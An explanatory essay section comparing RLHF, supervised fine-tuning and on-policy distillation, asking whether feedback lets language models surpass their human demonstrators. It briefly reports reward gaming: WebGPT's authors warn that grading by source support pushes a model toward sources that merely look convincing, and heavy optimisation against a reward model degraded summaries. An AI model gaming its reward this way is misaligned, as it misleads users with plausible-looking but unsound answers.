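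A perfect imitation of the human writers would be preferred to their text 50 per cent of the time. The large SFT model reached 43 per cent, while the feedback-trained model reached 65 per cent even after the adjustment for length. Distribution shift is also unlikely to explain the gain, because errors have little room to accumulate in texts of 48 tokens or fewer.

Low-temperature sampling cannot explain the gain either. Stiennon and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of zero because that gave the best summaries. The SFT models therefore already had the advantage that let the chess models outplay the people they learned from, yet people still preferred the Reddit users' summaries to those of the largest SFT model more often than not.

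The annotators also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top mark to 45 per cent of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries, compared with 23 per cent of the Reddit users' and 20 per cent of those from an SFT model of the same size. The improvement was largest in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary contained.

In theory, a learner needs an accurate enough reward to surpass its demonstrators, and several checks suggest that this one was accurate on ordinary summaries. When contractors made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83 per cent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84 per cent of the time. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher in 97 per cent of cases. On news articles, which its training comparisons did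 not include, it agreed with annotators 66.5 per cent of the time, while annotators agreed with one another 66.9 per cent of the time. The accuracy had limits, since much stronger optimisation against an earlier reward model made the summaries worse.

Combining judgements also increased agreement with the researchers, as Condorcet's theorem would predict. A single annotator agreed with them on 72 per cent of training comparisons, and the most common choice among three annotators matched theirs on 77 per cent. The team still collected only one judgement for most pairs, to cover as many pairs as possible.

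### How good were the human summaries?

The Reddit users were given no instructions or pay, and they had no reason to write for a stranger who would read only the summary. In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, a man about to go on a beach date says in his post that he is "a bit scared", but in his summary that he is "terrified". Reddit writers may exaggerate for effect, whereas the annotators rated summaries for accuracy and coverage.

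OpenAI concluded that its models had probably not reached human-level performance, because the human summaries were not the best that people could write. It also reported that the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the Reddit users' summaries. By this estimate, the model had learned to write summaries much better than the average demonstration, but some demonstrators had already reached that level. This fits the theory that RLHF makes rare good answers common.

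A model's win over human text can mean little when the human text is poor, as the study's results on news articles show. Stiennon and colleagues tested models on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The standard human reference summaries for these articles are the "highlights" published on the news sites. Annotators rated each summary from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
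|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news, 6.7 billion parameters | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The annotators rated an article's first three sentences well above the human reference. Length accounts for much of the difference, but a regression that adjusted for length still predicted a slightly higher rating, 5.68, for openings as long as the references. The team suspected a mistake and examined 143 cases. In 20 of them, annotators had rated the opening sentences at least three points above the reference. The reference left out a key point in 13 of these 20, often because its author assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10 of the 20, it contained information that was not in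 the article.

T5, a Google language model, learned from the human references without any training on human preferences. Its summaries were almost the same length as the references and received higher ratings. An imitator can therefore outscore its demonstrations on this test without RLHF, although T5 copied extensively from the articles. The other imitator in the table trained on news scored 5.40, slightly below the references.

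Another weakness is that the annotators spent thousands of hours on comparisons and none on writing demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have needed an SFT model trained on high-quality demonstrations that took a similar amount of time to write, but they could not afford to collect these. Without that model, the result may partly reflect a difference between two groups of people. Carefully trained contractors might write better summaries than Reddit users, so a model that only imitated the contractors might also beat the Reddit users.

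A small study on the same data makes this more plausible. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues wrote comments on 100 summaries by InstructGPT. The model then rewrote each summary 20 times in response to the comment, and a program picked the rewrite closest in meaning to the comment. GPT-3, fine-tuned on the 100 chosen rewrites, won 51 per cent of comparisons with the Reddit users' summaries. It reached this level by imitating improved text, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

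InstructGPT won only 35 per cent of comparisons in the same test, despite RLHF on many kinds of requests. So RLHF on general requests did not guarantee that a model would beat casual writers at a particular task. The test used 100 posts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 5 points. Its judges also followed a different rubric from the one in the 2020 study.

### Demonstrators with the same tools

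*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared a model with people doing the same task under the same rules. The task was to answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, used a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, then wrote an answer citing the passages it had collected. The human demonstrators used a graphical version of the same browser, with essentially the same information and actions.

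Contractors, most with a university degree, provided about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. The instructions for both tasks stressed relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy sources, so the demonstrators were trying to write text with the qualities the judges were told to look for.

The best system combined SFT with best-of-n. For each question, the SFT model browsed and answered 64 times, and a reward model picked one of the answers. Annotators preferred these to the demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time. The Reddit comparison is weaker evidence, since many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort answers, and annotators may have recognised the human answers by their style.

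Nakano and colleagues infer that human feedback was essential, because imitation alone should not win more than half the time. They add that an imitator might still do so if it made fewer random mistakes than its demonstrators, which is the effect seen in chess. The SFT model's results make this unlikely here. Annotators preferred the best-of-64 answers to the SFT model's single answers 68 per cent of the time. If we apply the Bradley-Terry formula to both results, we can estimate how the SFT model would have fared against the demonstrators:

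$$\log\frac{0.56}{0.44} - \log\frac{0.68}{0.32} = 0.24 - 0.75 = -0.51, \qquad \sigma(-0.51) \approx 0.37$$

The SFT model would have beaten the demonstrators about 37 per cent of the time. On this scale, best-of-64 improved on the SFT model by 0.75 points. The first 0.51 points only brought it level with the demonstrators, and the remaining 0.24 took it past them. About two thirds of the gain could therefore come from correcting the SFT model's weak imitation of the demonstrators, and about one third is improvement beyond them.

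The same calculation for the Reddit summaries gives a repair share of about a quarter, with the largest SFT model as the imitator. The true share is probably higher, because that model was bigger than the feedback-trained one and should have needed less repair. Still, theory predicts a lower share here than for WebGPT, whose demonstrators were more careful than the Reddit users and so left less room for a model to surpass them.

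Some of the repair may be making up for too few examples in the SFT model's training, rather than correcting exposure bias. Each doubling of demonstrations raised a policy's score by about 0.13. If that trend continued, closing a gap of 0.51 would take nearly four doublings, or about 90,000 demonstrations. At 15 minutes each, they would take more than 22,000 hours.

The contractors spent about 1,600 hours on demonstrations and 3,600 on comparisons, so this study also lacks an SFT model trained with an equal amount of human effort. Much of the gap that Nakano and colleagues first saw between SFT and reinforcement learning disappeared when they adjusted the SFT model's sampling temperature and length of training. A study that compares RLHF with a carelessly tuned SFT model will therefore exaggerate the benefit of feedback.

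Best-of-64 also gives the model an advantage unrelated to its judgement. A demonstrator researched and wrote one answer, while the model made 64 attempts and could keep one in which the search happened to go well. With a single attempt, the policy trained by reinforcement learning won 58 per cent of comparisons against the SFT model. By the formula above, it would have won about 45 per cent against the demonstrators, so in this study the model surpassed people only with many attempts per question.

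WebGPT's answers were about as accurate as the demonstrators', so annotators probably preferred them overall largely for other qualities. The annotators checked whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. Nakano and colleagues warn that this encourages a model to choose sources that look convincing, and they saw early signs of it. WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question.

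On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, WebGPT's answers were true 75 per cent of the time and both true and informative 54 per cent of the time. This was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. WebGPT had outperformed its demonstrators on the kind of question it was trained on.

### Summaries of whole books

In OpenAI's next summarisation project, the model remained much worse than people at the task. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise novels, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of these summaries, and so on until one summary was left. Annotators wrote demonstrations and compared outputs at every level.

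For the test, the team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two contractors read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The largest model trained with RLHF clearly beat an SFT model of the same size, which the team sampled at the best of three temperatures. On average, though, people's summaries were significantly better than either model's. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries earned a 6, and just over 15 per cent a 5.

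The model's summaries often read like lists of events, partly because under this method the model never saw a whole book at once. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model, which had only that passage, wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage.

The annotators who gave feedback during training also judged each summary only against the text the model had received. At higher levels that text was itself made up of summaries, so they could not notice what an earlier step had lost. The people who wrote the competing summaries had read the whole book. RLHF took the model past the human writers only on Reddit, where every annotator could read the entire post in a minute. This fits the view that the annotators' judgement sets the limit, but the model's short context window would have held it back on books anyway.

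Exposure bias also appears here in an unusual form. At higher levels the model's input is its own earlier summaries, so mistakes in one step carry over into the next. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. More training on the lowest level usually led to better summaries one level up. But reinforcement learning on the full procedure, including the model's own intermediate summaries, did no better than training on the first part of each book. The reward for a low-level summary did not depend on whether it helped a later step, so RLHF could do little to correct errors that became visible only at the end.

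Unlike the Reddit experiment, the study also had the same trained annotators write demonstrations and make comparisons for a single task, summarising short passages. The team used this data to train models with 6 billion parameters.

| RLHF model's data | SFT model's data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 demonstrations | About equal |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 20,000 demonstrations | RLHF clearly better |

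Annotators made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote demonstrations, so the larger RLHF dataset took about as much time to produce as 13,000 demonstrations. The model trained with it still outperformed the one trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, with good demonstrations from the same people, comparisons became more useful than further demonstrations once the model had about 10,000 demonstrations. This weakens the objection that RLHF wins only because its developers put more human effort into it. But the experiment compares one model with another, so it doesn't show whether the RLHF model wrote better passage summaries than its demonstrators. The correction view can also explain the result, if the comparisons removed drift that further demonstrations could not.

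### Two readings of Llama 2

The two views differ on how to interpret a plot in *Llama 2*, which shows the reward model's scores for answers from successive versions of Meta's chatbot, from SFT models to RLHF models. With each version, the scores shift upwards and the worst answers become rarer. *Llama 2* concludes that RLHF takes a model beyond what human annotators could write. The sceptic points out that the SFT model trained on Meta's own demonstrations already scores nearly as high as the RLHF models, so RLHF may have done little more than repair exposure bias.

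The plot does not support Meta's conclusion, because a model that wrote like a competent annotator on every prompt would produce the same shift. Meta would need separate evidence that the model writes in ways no annotator would attempt. Its human evaluation, on about 4,000 prompts, compared Llama 2 with other chatbots, not with the annotators.

The sceptic's reading has a different problem, which is that the plot has no curve for the human demonstrations. Exposure bias would appear as a gap between the SFT model's answers and the demonstrations it learned from, so we can't measure it without the demonstrations' scores. The distance between the SFT and RLHF models is the size of RLHF's gain, but we can't tell from it whether the gain lies below or above the human level.

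*Llama 2* also reports a comparison by hand of annotators' answers with the SFT model's on 180 examples. Meta's team was surprised to find the model's answers often competitive, and moved effort from demonstrations to preference comparisons. If the SFT model was already close to the annotators, it had little exposure bias left for RLHF to correct, and whatever RLHF added would lie mostly above the annotators' level. Even a small gain over such a model would not be evidence that RLHF was correcting distribution shift. This support is limited because the developers judged their own model and published no win rate.

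The sceptic also notes that the SFT model scores far above a curve labelled "Mix", which he takes to be the pretrained model. The caption describes a progression from SFT models, in the plural, to RLHF, so "Mix" is more likely to be an SFT model trained on mixed public data. Meta had found that a few thousand carefully written examples worked better than millions from other sources. If so, the large gap shows the value of good demonstrations and doesn't measure how much of the total improvement comes from SFT.

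Both readings also depend on treating reward scores as if they were human verdicts. Meta did check the scores against ratings by three annotators and found them well calibrated overall. But when annotators called one answer "significantly better", the helpfulness reward model picked the same answer 81 per cent of the time, and when they called the difference negligible or were unsure, it did so only 55 per cent of the time. Meta also trained the reward model with an extra term $m$, which is larger when annotators reported a bigger difference:

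$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

This pushes the scores of clearly different answers further apart, so the usual formula cannot convert a distance on the plot into a win rate. Two curves may look close even though people would notice a difference, or look far apart even though people would not.

A reward model may also favour the policy that trained on it. Meta acknowledged this risk and also had GPT-4 judge Llama 2 against ChatGPT. Llama 2's advantage shrank with GPT-4 as the judge, though the latest version still won more than 60 per cent of the time. When people compared the largest Llama 2 with ChatGPT, it won 36 per cent and tied 31.5 per cent, which comes to 52 per cent if a tie counts as half a win. Llama 2's lead was smaller with more independent judges, but the prompts were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

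The label "RLHF" can be misleading here, because Meta used only rejection sampling up to the fourth of its five RLHF versions. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the next version learned to imitate the chosen answers. This is SFT on selected model text. Human comparisons made the selection possible, but Meta added policy-gradient reinforcement learning only at the end.

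### Comparisons with professionals

More recent tests compare models with working professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that professionals from 44 occupations supplied from their own work, along with the finished product for each. These professionals had 14 years' experience on average. A task took them an average of seven hours and could require a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. Other experts from the same occupation then ranked the model's and the professional's work without being told which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison.

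On the 220 published tasks, the experts judged work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons, so the professionals won slightly more than half. WebGPT's 56 per cent counts a tie as half a win, and the newer figure would be lower if ties were counted that way. However, the newer model's opponents were much stronger than paid contractors answering Reddit questions. The result is from October 2025. OpenAI's models had been improving roughly linearly on these tasks, and later models have probably overtaken the professionals.

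The experts judged appearance as well as substance. Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Two experts agreed about 71 per cent of the time, close to the rate among annotators of Reddit summaries. Some experts may have recognised a model by its style, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

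According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than physicians on HealthBench by April 2025. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, scores answers to health questions on accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and instruction following. In the first round, answers that doctors wrote without help scored lowest, but doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them.

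The first round illustrates the gap between judging and producing. Doctors whose own answers scored below the model's could still find and fix problems in the model's answers, so the model could still learn from their feedback. As models improve, they leave less for people to correct.

GPT-4.1 scored the answers on HealthBench and was also one of the winners. The Decoder reports that OpenAI checked its scoring against doctors' and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. This makes a gross error unlikely, but the scoring could still be biased toward GPT-4.1's own answers. A checklist may also reward an answer for mentioning many relevant points that a busy doctor might leave out on purpose.

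Even a clear win over professionals would not show that RLHF was the cause, because the professionals in these tests were not the models' demonstrators. A model could beat any one of them by imitation alone if it had learned from people who were better at the task, or from text by thousands of specialists during pretraining. A model compared with an individual physician, for example, has been trained on textbooks from every specialty.

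RLHF is also only one of several stages in these models' training. A model's ability to write correct spreadsheet formulas, for example, may come more from training with automatic checks than from training on human preferences.

Test conditions also affect the results. Patwardhan and colleagues gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code, and found that the models did better when allowed to reason for longer. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work and inspect the layout raised its win rate by 5 percentage points without further training. That gain is nearly as large as WebGPT's lead over its demonstrators.

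To measure how much RLHF contributes, a developer would have to give the same tasks to copies of one model saved before and after RLHF, with the same tools, prompts and number of attempts. GDPval and HealthBench test finished products, and developers rarely release the intermediate copies.

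## Experiments on how much correcting the mismatch gains

Comparisons with human text measure finished models, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from correcting the mismatch. An experimenter can isolate that part by training a model on text it generates itself, with no standard of quality beyond a teacher model's behaviour. On-policy distillation comes closest to this. In distillation, a language model called the student is trained to match the probabilities of another, usually larger, model called the teacher. Because the teacher is a model, it can grade every token the student generates.

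### How on-policy distillation works

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, start with a student that has already had SFT. The student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. At each position $n$ the teacher reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then reduces the distance between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the $L_y$ tokens of the answer:

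$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid y_{<n}, x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid y_{<n}, x)\big)\right]$$

Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and the teacher's distributions, and $D$ is a distance measure such as the KL divergence. The method is DAgger with the teacher model as the expert. Ordinary distillation uses the same formula but takes $y$ from a fixed dataset. The loss reaches zero when the student exactly matches the teacher, so it doesn't reward an answer for being better than the teacher's.

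*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates the teacher's grading with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. A human annotator comparing whole answers would have rejected the result without locating the mistake.

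### Gains over ordinary imitation

Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 to 800 million. In summarisation, on-policy distillation improved on the SFT starting point 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did, averaged over student sizes. The ratio was 1.7 in translation and 1.9 in arithmetic. On news summaries, a student trained by on-policy distillation on 5 per cent of the articles, without any human-written summaries, beat one trained by ordinary distillation on the full dataset.

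Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows larger gains for a student with 8 billion parameters. All three rows start from the same model, which had first been trained on fixed answers from the teacher. Scores are percentages on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0 | 42.8 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 17,920 |
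| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 1,800 |

The 19 points on AIME 2024 should not all be credited to repairing exposure bias, because the model in the last row also had further training and new information from a teacher. In a similar experiment, Thinking Machines raised a student model's score from 60 to 70 per cent with about 77,000 prompts. Extrapolating from the earlier part of the run, the company estimates that ordinary distillation would also have reached 70 per cent, after about 2 million prompts and with 9 to 30 times as much computation. If that estimate is right, exposure bias made imitation require more data and computation but did not prevent it from reaching the higher score.

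A cleaner test changes only who wrote the text that the student continues. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* with a 0.6-billion-parameter student and two larger teachers, keeping the loss, the optimiser and the number of training steps the same. Training on the student's own text raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 1.80 percentage points on average. The gain was 3.55 points when training covered up to 4,096 tokens of each answer. The overall average implies that the gain was close to zero when training covered only the first 128 tokens.

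This fits the correction view's prediction that gains should grow with length. But the gains are small, and Zhao, Xin and colleagues found a larger one, 2.45 points on average, from switching the direction of the KL divergence from the one SFT minimises (forward) to the one RLHF minimises (reverse), whether the teacher or the student had written the text. On-policy distillation normally changes both the text and the loss, so some of its gain over SFT comes from the loss rather than from the student's own text. Generating that text also takes computation, so the teacher's text could be the better choice if the two were compared at equal computation instead of equal steps.

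### The teacher has to understand the student's text

DAgger's guarantee assumes an expert who can choose the right action in any state the learner reaches, which a teacher model may not be able to do. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 17 student-teacher pairs. It compared the standard method, in which the student keeps writing new answers as it learns, with a version in which the student writes one set of answers before training and the teacher grades only those. The fixed answers led to better results in 14 of the 17 pairs.

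The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions for three of the pairs. The last column is the share of the original gap between student and teacher that the standard method closed.

| Student and teacher | Student before | Standard method | Fixed student answers | Teacher | Gap closed by standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, 4B teacher | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 | 45% |
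| Qwen3 4B, 30B teacher | 18.3 | 44.9 | 57.4 | 62.1 | 61% |
| Nemotron 30B, specialist of the same size | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 96% |

In the first two pairs, the student and teacher often predicted different next tokens. As the student trained, its answers grew longer and less like what the teacher would write, and the teacher's grades became less useful. The Nemotron student and teacher were already similar, and for that pair the standard method worked as well as using the fixed answers.

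However, when Zhao, Fu and colleagues replaced the fixed student answers with fixed teacher answers, the results were worse in both pairs they tried. So exposure bias did affect these models, although reducing it did not require fresh samples.

A more capable teacher doesn't always help. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the best-performing teacher was the least effective, because its grades did not separate the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, of two teachers with similar benchmark scores, the one whose predictions overlapped more with the student's was the better teacher.

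### Do students pass their teachers?

Student models sometimes outperform their teachers, at least for a while. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' tests, the student and the teacher had the same size and design, and the teacher had been fine-tuned on school arithmetic problems. Before distillation, the teacher solved 20.5 per cent of the test problems and the student solved 14.4 per cent. Afterwards, the student did better than the teacher.

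Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, found a larger effect with weaker students. Their models carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. A small Gemma model began with a success rate of 16.5 per cent, while its teacher's was 68.9 per cent. The small model's rate rose to 82.8 per cent during on-policy distillation, then fell to 73.7 per cent by the end of training.

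One task in which a student had to heat an apple and put it on a side table shows how this can happen. At first the student almost never chose to go to the microwave, but within 15 updates the teacher had raised the probability of that step to 0.87. The student already gave the next step, heating the apple, a probability of 0.82. The teacher gave it only 0.076, so training pulled the student away from a correct choice. But the student's probability of heating the apple had fallen only to 0.58 by the time it learned to find the microwave, and it completed the task.

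Zhong and colleagues describe the general case with a task that needs two correct decisions. Suppose the teacher gets each one right with probability 0.83, so it succeeds $0.83^2 = 69$ per cent of the time. The student starts at 0.99 on one decision and 0.10 on the other, and succeeds about 10 per cent of the time. If the weak decision improves before the strong one deteriorates, the student briefly succeeds

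$$0.99 \times 0.83 = 82 \text{ per cent}$$

of the time. Further training brings both probabilities to 0.83 and the success rate back to 69 per cent. The loss falls throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not notice that the student was getting worse. In this model a student that is no better than its teacher at either decision can never overtake it.

Imitation theory allows for such accidental wins and also predicts the decline. Averaged over three benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues' Qwen student finished at 53.3 per cent, compared with 52.2 for its teacher. Their Gemma student finished level with its teacher at 56.0 per cent.

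The students needed extra information to keep their lead over their teachers. Zhong and colleagues added a record of whether each attempt had succeeded to the training. In successful attempts, they switched off the teacher's corrections for choices to which the teacher gave a lower probability than the student did. On the household tasks, the two students then finished at 91.0 and 88.9 per cent, above their teachers and above their own earlier peaks. The record of success carries information about quality that the teacher's probabilities do not contain. Similarly, when Agarwal and colleagues combined distillation in summarisation with a reward for summaries that follow from the article, the student became more factually consistent than its teacher.

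Other modified forms of on-policy distillation have produced students that outscored their teachers where the plain form did not. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student trained with a modified method scored 76.1 per cent on six tasks. Its teacher scored 73.8 per cent, and the student trained with plain on-policy distillation scored lower than the teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports the same pattern on a set of logic puzzles.

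*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) changes the target itself. Its training signal adds a term that compares the teacher $\pi^*$ with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Working out which policy is optimal under that signal gives

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the target is the teacher. With $\lambda = 2$, if the reference model gives a good answer 20 per cent of the time and the teacher 60 per cent, the target gives one 90 per cent. This target has the same form as the optimum of RLHF, with the difference between teacher and reference replacing a reward from human comparisons. It helps only if the teacher differs from the reference mostly by being better, because it also exaggerates whatever the teacher does worse than the reference.

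The gain from distillation is also limited by what the student can already do. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports that distillation mostly helped small students with problems they could already solve in some attempts. Even after distillation, their success rate on a single attempt stayed below the share of problems they had previously solved at least once in many attempts. The Qwen3 report does show a rise in the share of AIME 2024 problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent, but that year's competition had 30 problems, so the rise amounts to one problem.

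### Using only demonstrations and the model's own samples

When the teachers are people, nobody knows the probabilities they would give to each token. A classifier can stand in for them, as in generative adversarial imitation learning. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes how one trains a network $D$ to estimate the probability that an answer came from the demonstrators rather than the model. At its best, this network satisfies

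$$\log\frac{D(y)}{1-D(y)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

A teacher model would supply the right-hand side in on-policy distillation with the reverse divergence. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) tested IRL on language models. IRL performed better than standard SFT on the same demonstrations, particularly in keeping outputs diverse while improving at the task. This supports the claim that SFT doesn't use all the value of demonstrations.

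Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced a simpler method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). The model answers prompts from the SFT dataset and is then trained with a loss like DPO's, with the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The improved model then writes new answers for another round. SPIN raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had SFT from about 58 to 63 per cent on a set of standard benchmarks. The process stops when the model's answers match the demonstrations, so it has no way to push the model beyond them.

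It is puzzling that the model's own samples help at all, given a proof by Swamy and colleagues. They consider a version of SPIN in which the loss is linear in the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Its average gradient is the SFT gradient plus a term for the model's own answers, and that term is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

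If every answer the model writes gets the same penalty, the penalties cancel out, because probabilities add up to one. Linear SPIN therefore makes the same updates as SFT on average.

The published method uses a logistic loss, which gives more weight to pairs in which the model does not yet clearly favour the demonstration. The proof doesn't cover this loss, because unequal weights do not cancel. But at the start of each round the model is identical to its reference, so all the weights are equal and the first update again points in the same direction as SFT on average, even though it also uses the model's own text. Any gain over SFT must therefore come from the later reweighting or from practical matters such as the extra training.

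Correcting the mismatch can even do harm. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on its own answers, the model became worse at following instructions. The answers matched the model's distribution perfectly on average, but each batch differed from it by chance. The company suggests that these small differences pushed the model away from its starting point, after which the fixed answers no longer matched its distribution.

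### New kinds of prompt

In the summarisation experiment by Kirk and colleagues, RLHF's lead over SFT stayed roughly the same when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles, because both methods' scores fell by similar amounts. If part of RLHF's advantage came from handling unfamiliar prompts better, the lead should have widened. Best-of-16's score fell as much as SFT's, while the reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8 to 71.6 per cent, so Best-of-16's drop probably came from the SFT model that generated the candidates.

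In the instruction-following half of the study, the two methods lost about the same amount of performance on a moderately unfamiliar set of prompts. RLHF lost much less only on the hardest set, in which each prompt contained several steps that built on one another. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chatbots trained with RLHF do so well with real users, whose requests vary widely. A model wrote the reference answers and GPT-4 judged the responses, so these results don't show how either method compares with people.

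The gains came with a loss of diversity. When Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of the same post, those from the RLHF model were much more alike in wording and meaning than those from the SFT model. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Best-of-16 did not have this second effect, so using a reward model cannot fully explain it. Strengthening the KL penalty, which should keep the policy closer to the SFT model, lowered both performance and diversity.

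Chu, Zhai and colleagues found a sharper contrast in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules, for instance by giving the picture cards different values. What the models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to the new rules, while SFT mostly fitted them to the old rules and made them worse at the changed tasks than they were before training. The rewards came from a program that checked the answers, and reinforcement learning could do less well with an error-prone reward model. The models also needed some SFT before reinforcement learning, so that they would produce answers in a usable format.

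### Facts the model does not know

Schulman and Goldberg assume that demonstrations containing facts a model doesn't know teach it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first checked which factual questions a model could already answer, then fine-tuned it on datasets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, its rate of wrong answers on other questions rose in proportion.

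This supports the premise, with two qualifications. The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known before, so the damage went beyond bluffing about things it had never learned. And stopping training early, before the model had memorised the unknown facts, could have prevented most of the damage without any human feedback. The experiment did not include RLHF, so it doesn't measure how much of RLHF's advantage comes from avoiding this problem.

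Thinking Machines ran a related test by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on internal company documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the last row, the teacher was the original model. It restored most of the student's lost ability to follow instructions, and the student kept its new knowledge. The student did far better than its teacher on questions about the documents, because its training had included facts that the teacher's had not. Repairing one behaviour can make other abilities usable again, even though it adds no knowledge.

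### How far careful demonstrations go

If SFT did badly only because its demonstrations were poor, better demonstrations would remove much of the need for RLHF. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made this case by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without preference training. People judged the model's answers equal or better in 65 per cent of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4.

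These figures include ties, and the models compared had different pretraining, so they don't isolate the effect of RLHF. LIMA does show that a model can learn the manner of a good assistant from very few examples, but learning the manner doesn't guarantee doing the task well. Thinking Machines cites later work in which student models picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. In the company's own mathematics experiment, scores were still rising after 400,000 examples, so LIMA's 1,000 would have been far too few. OpenAI's experiment with book passages also counts against relying on demonstrations alone.

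### The share that repair can explain

Nobody has run on-policy distillation with an RLHF project's human demonstrators as the teacher, so any estimate for RLHF has to be indirect. About two thirds of WebGPT's gain over SFT lay below the demonstrators' level, as did about a quarter of the gain for the Reddit summaries. Correcting the mismatch would account for those full shares only if it closed the whole gap to the demonstrators. In the three pairs above, standard on-policy distillation closed between 45 and 96 per cent of the gap to the teacher. The same range would give roughly 30 to 65 per cent of the gain for WebGPT and 11 to 24 per cent for the Reddit summaries. This calculation is crude, because a small student may also fall short of its teacher for lack of capacity, which is separate from exposure bias.

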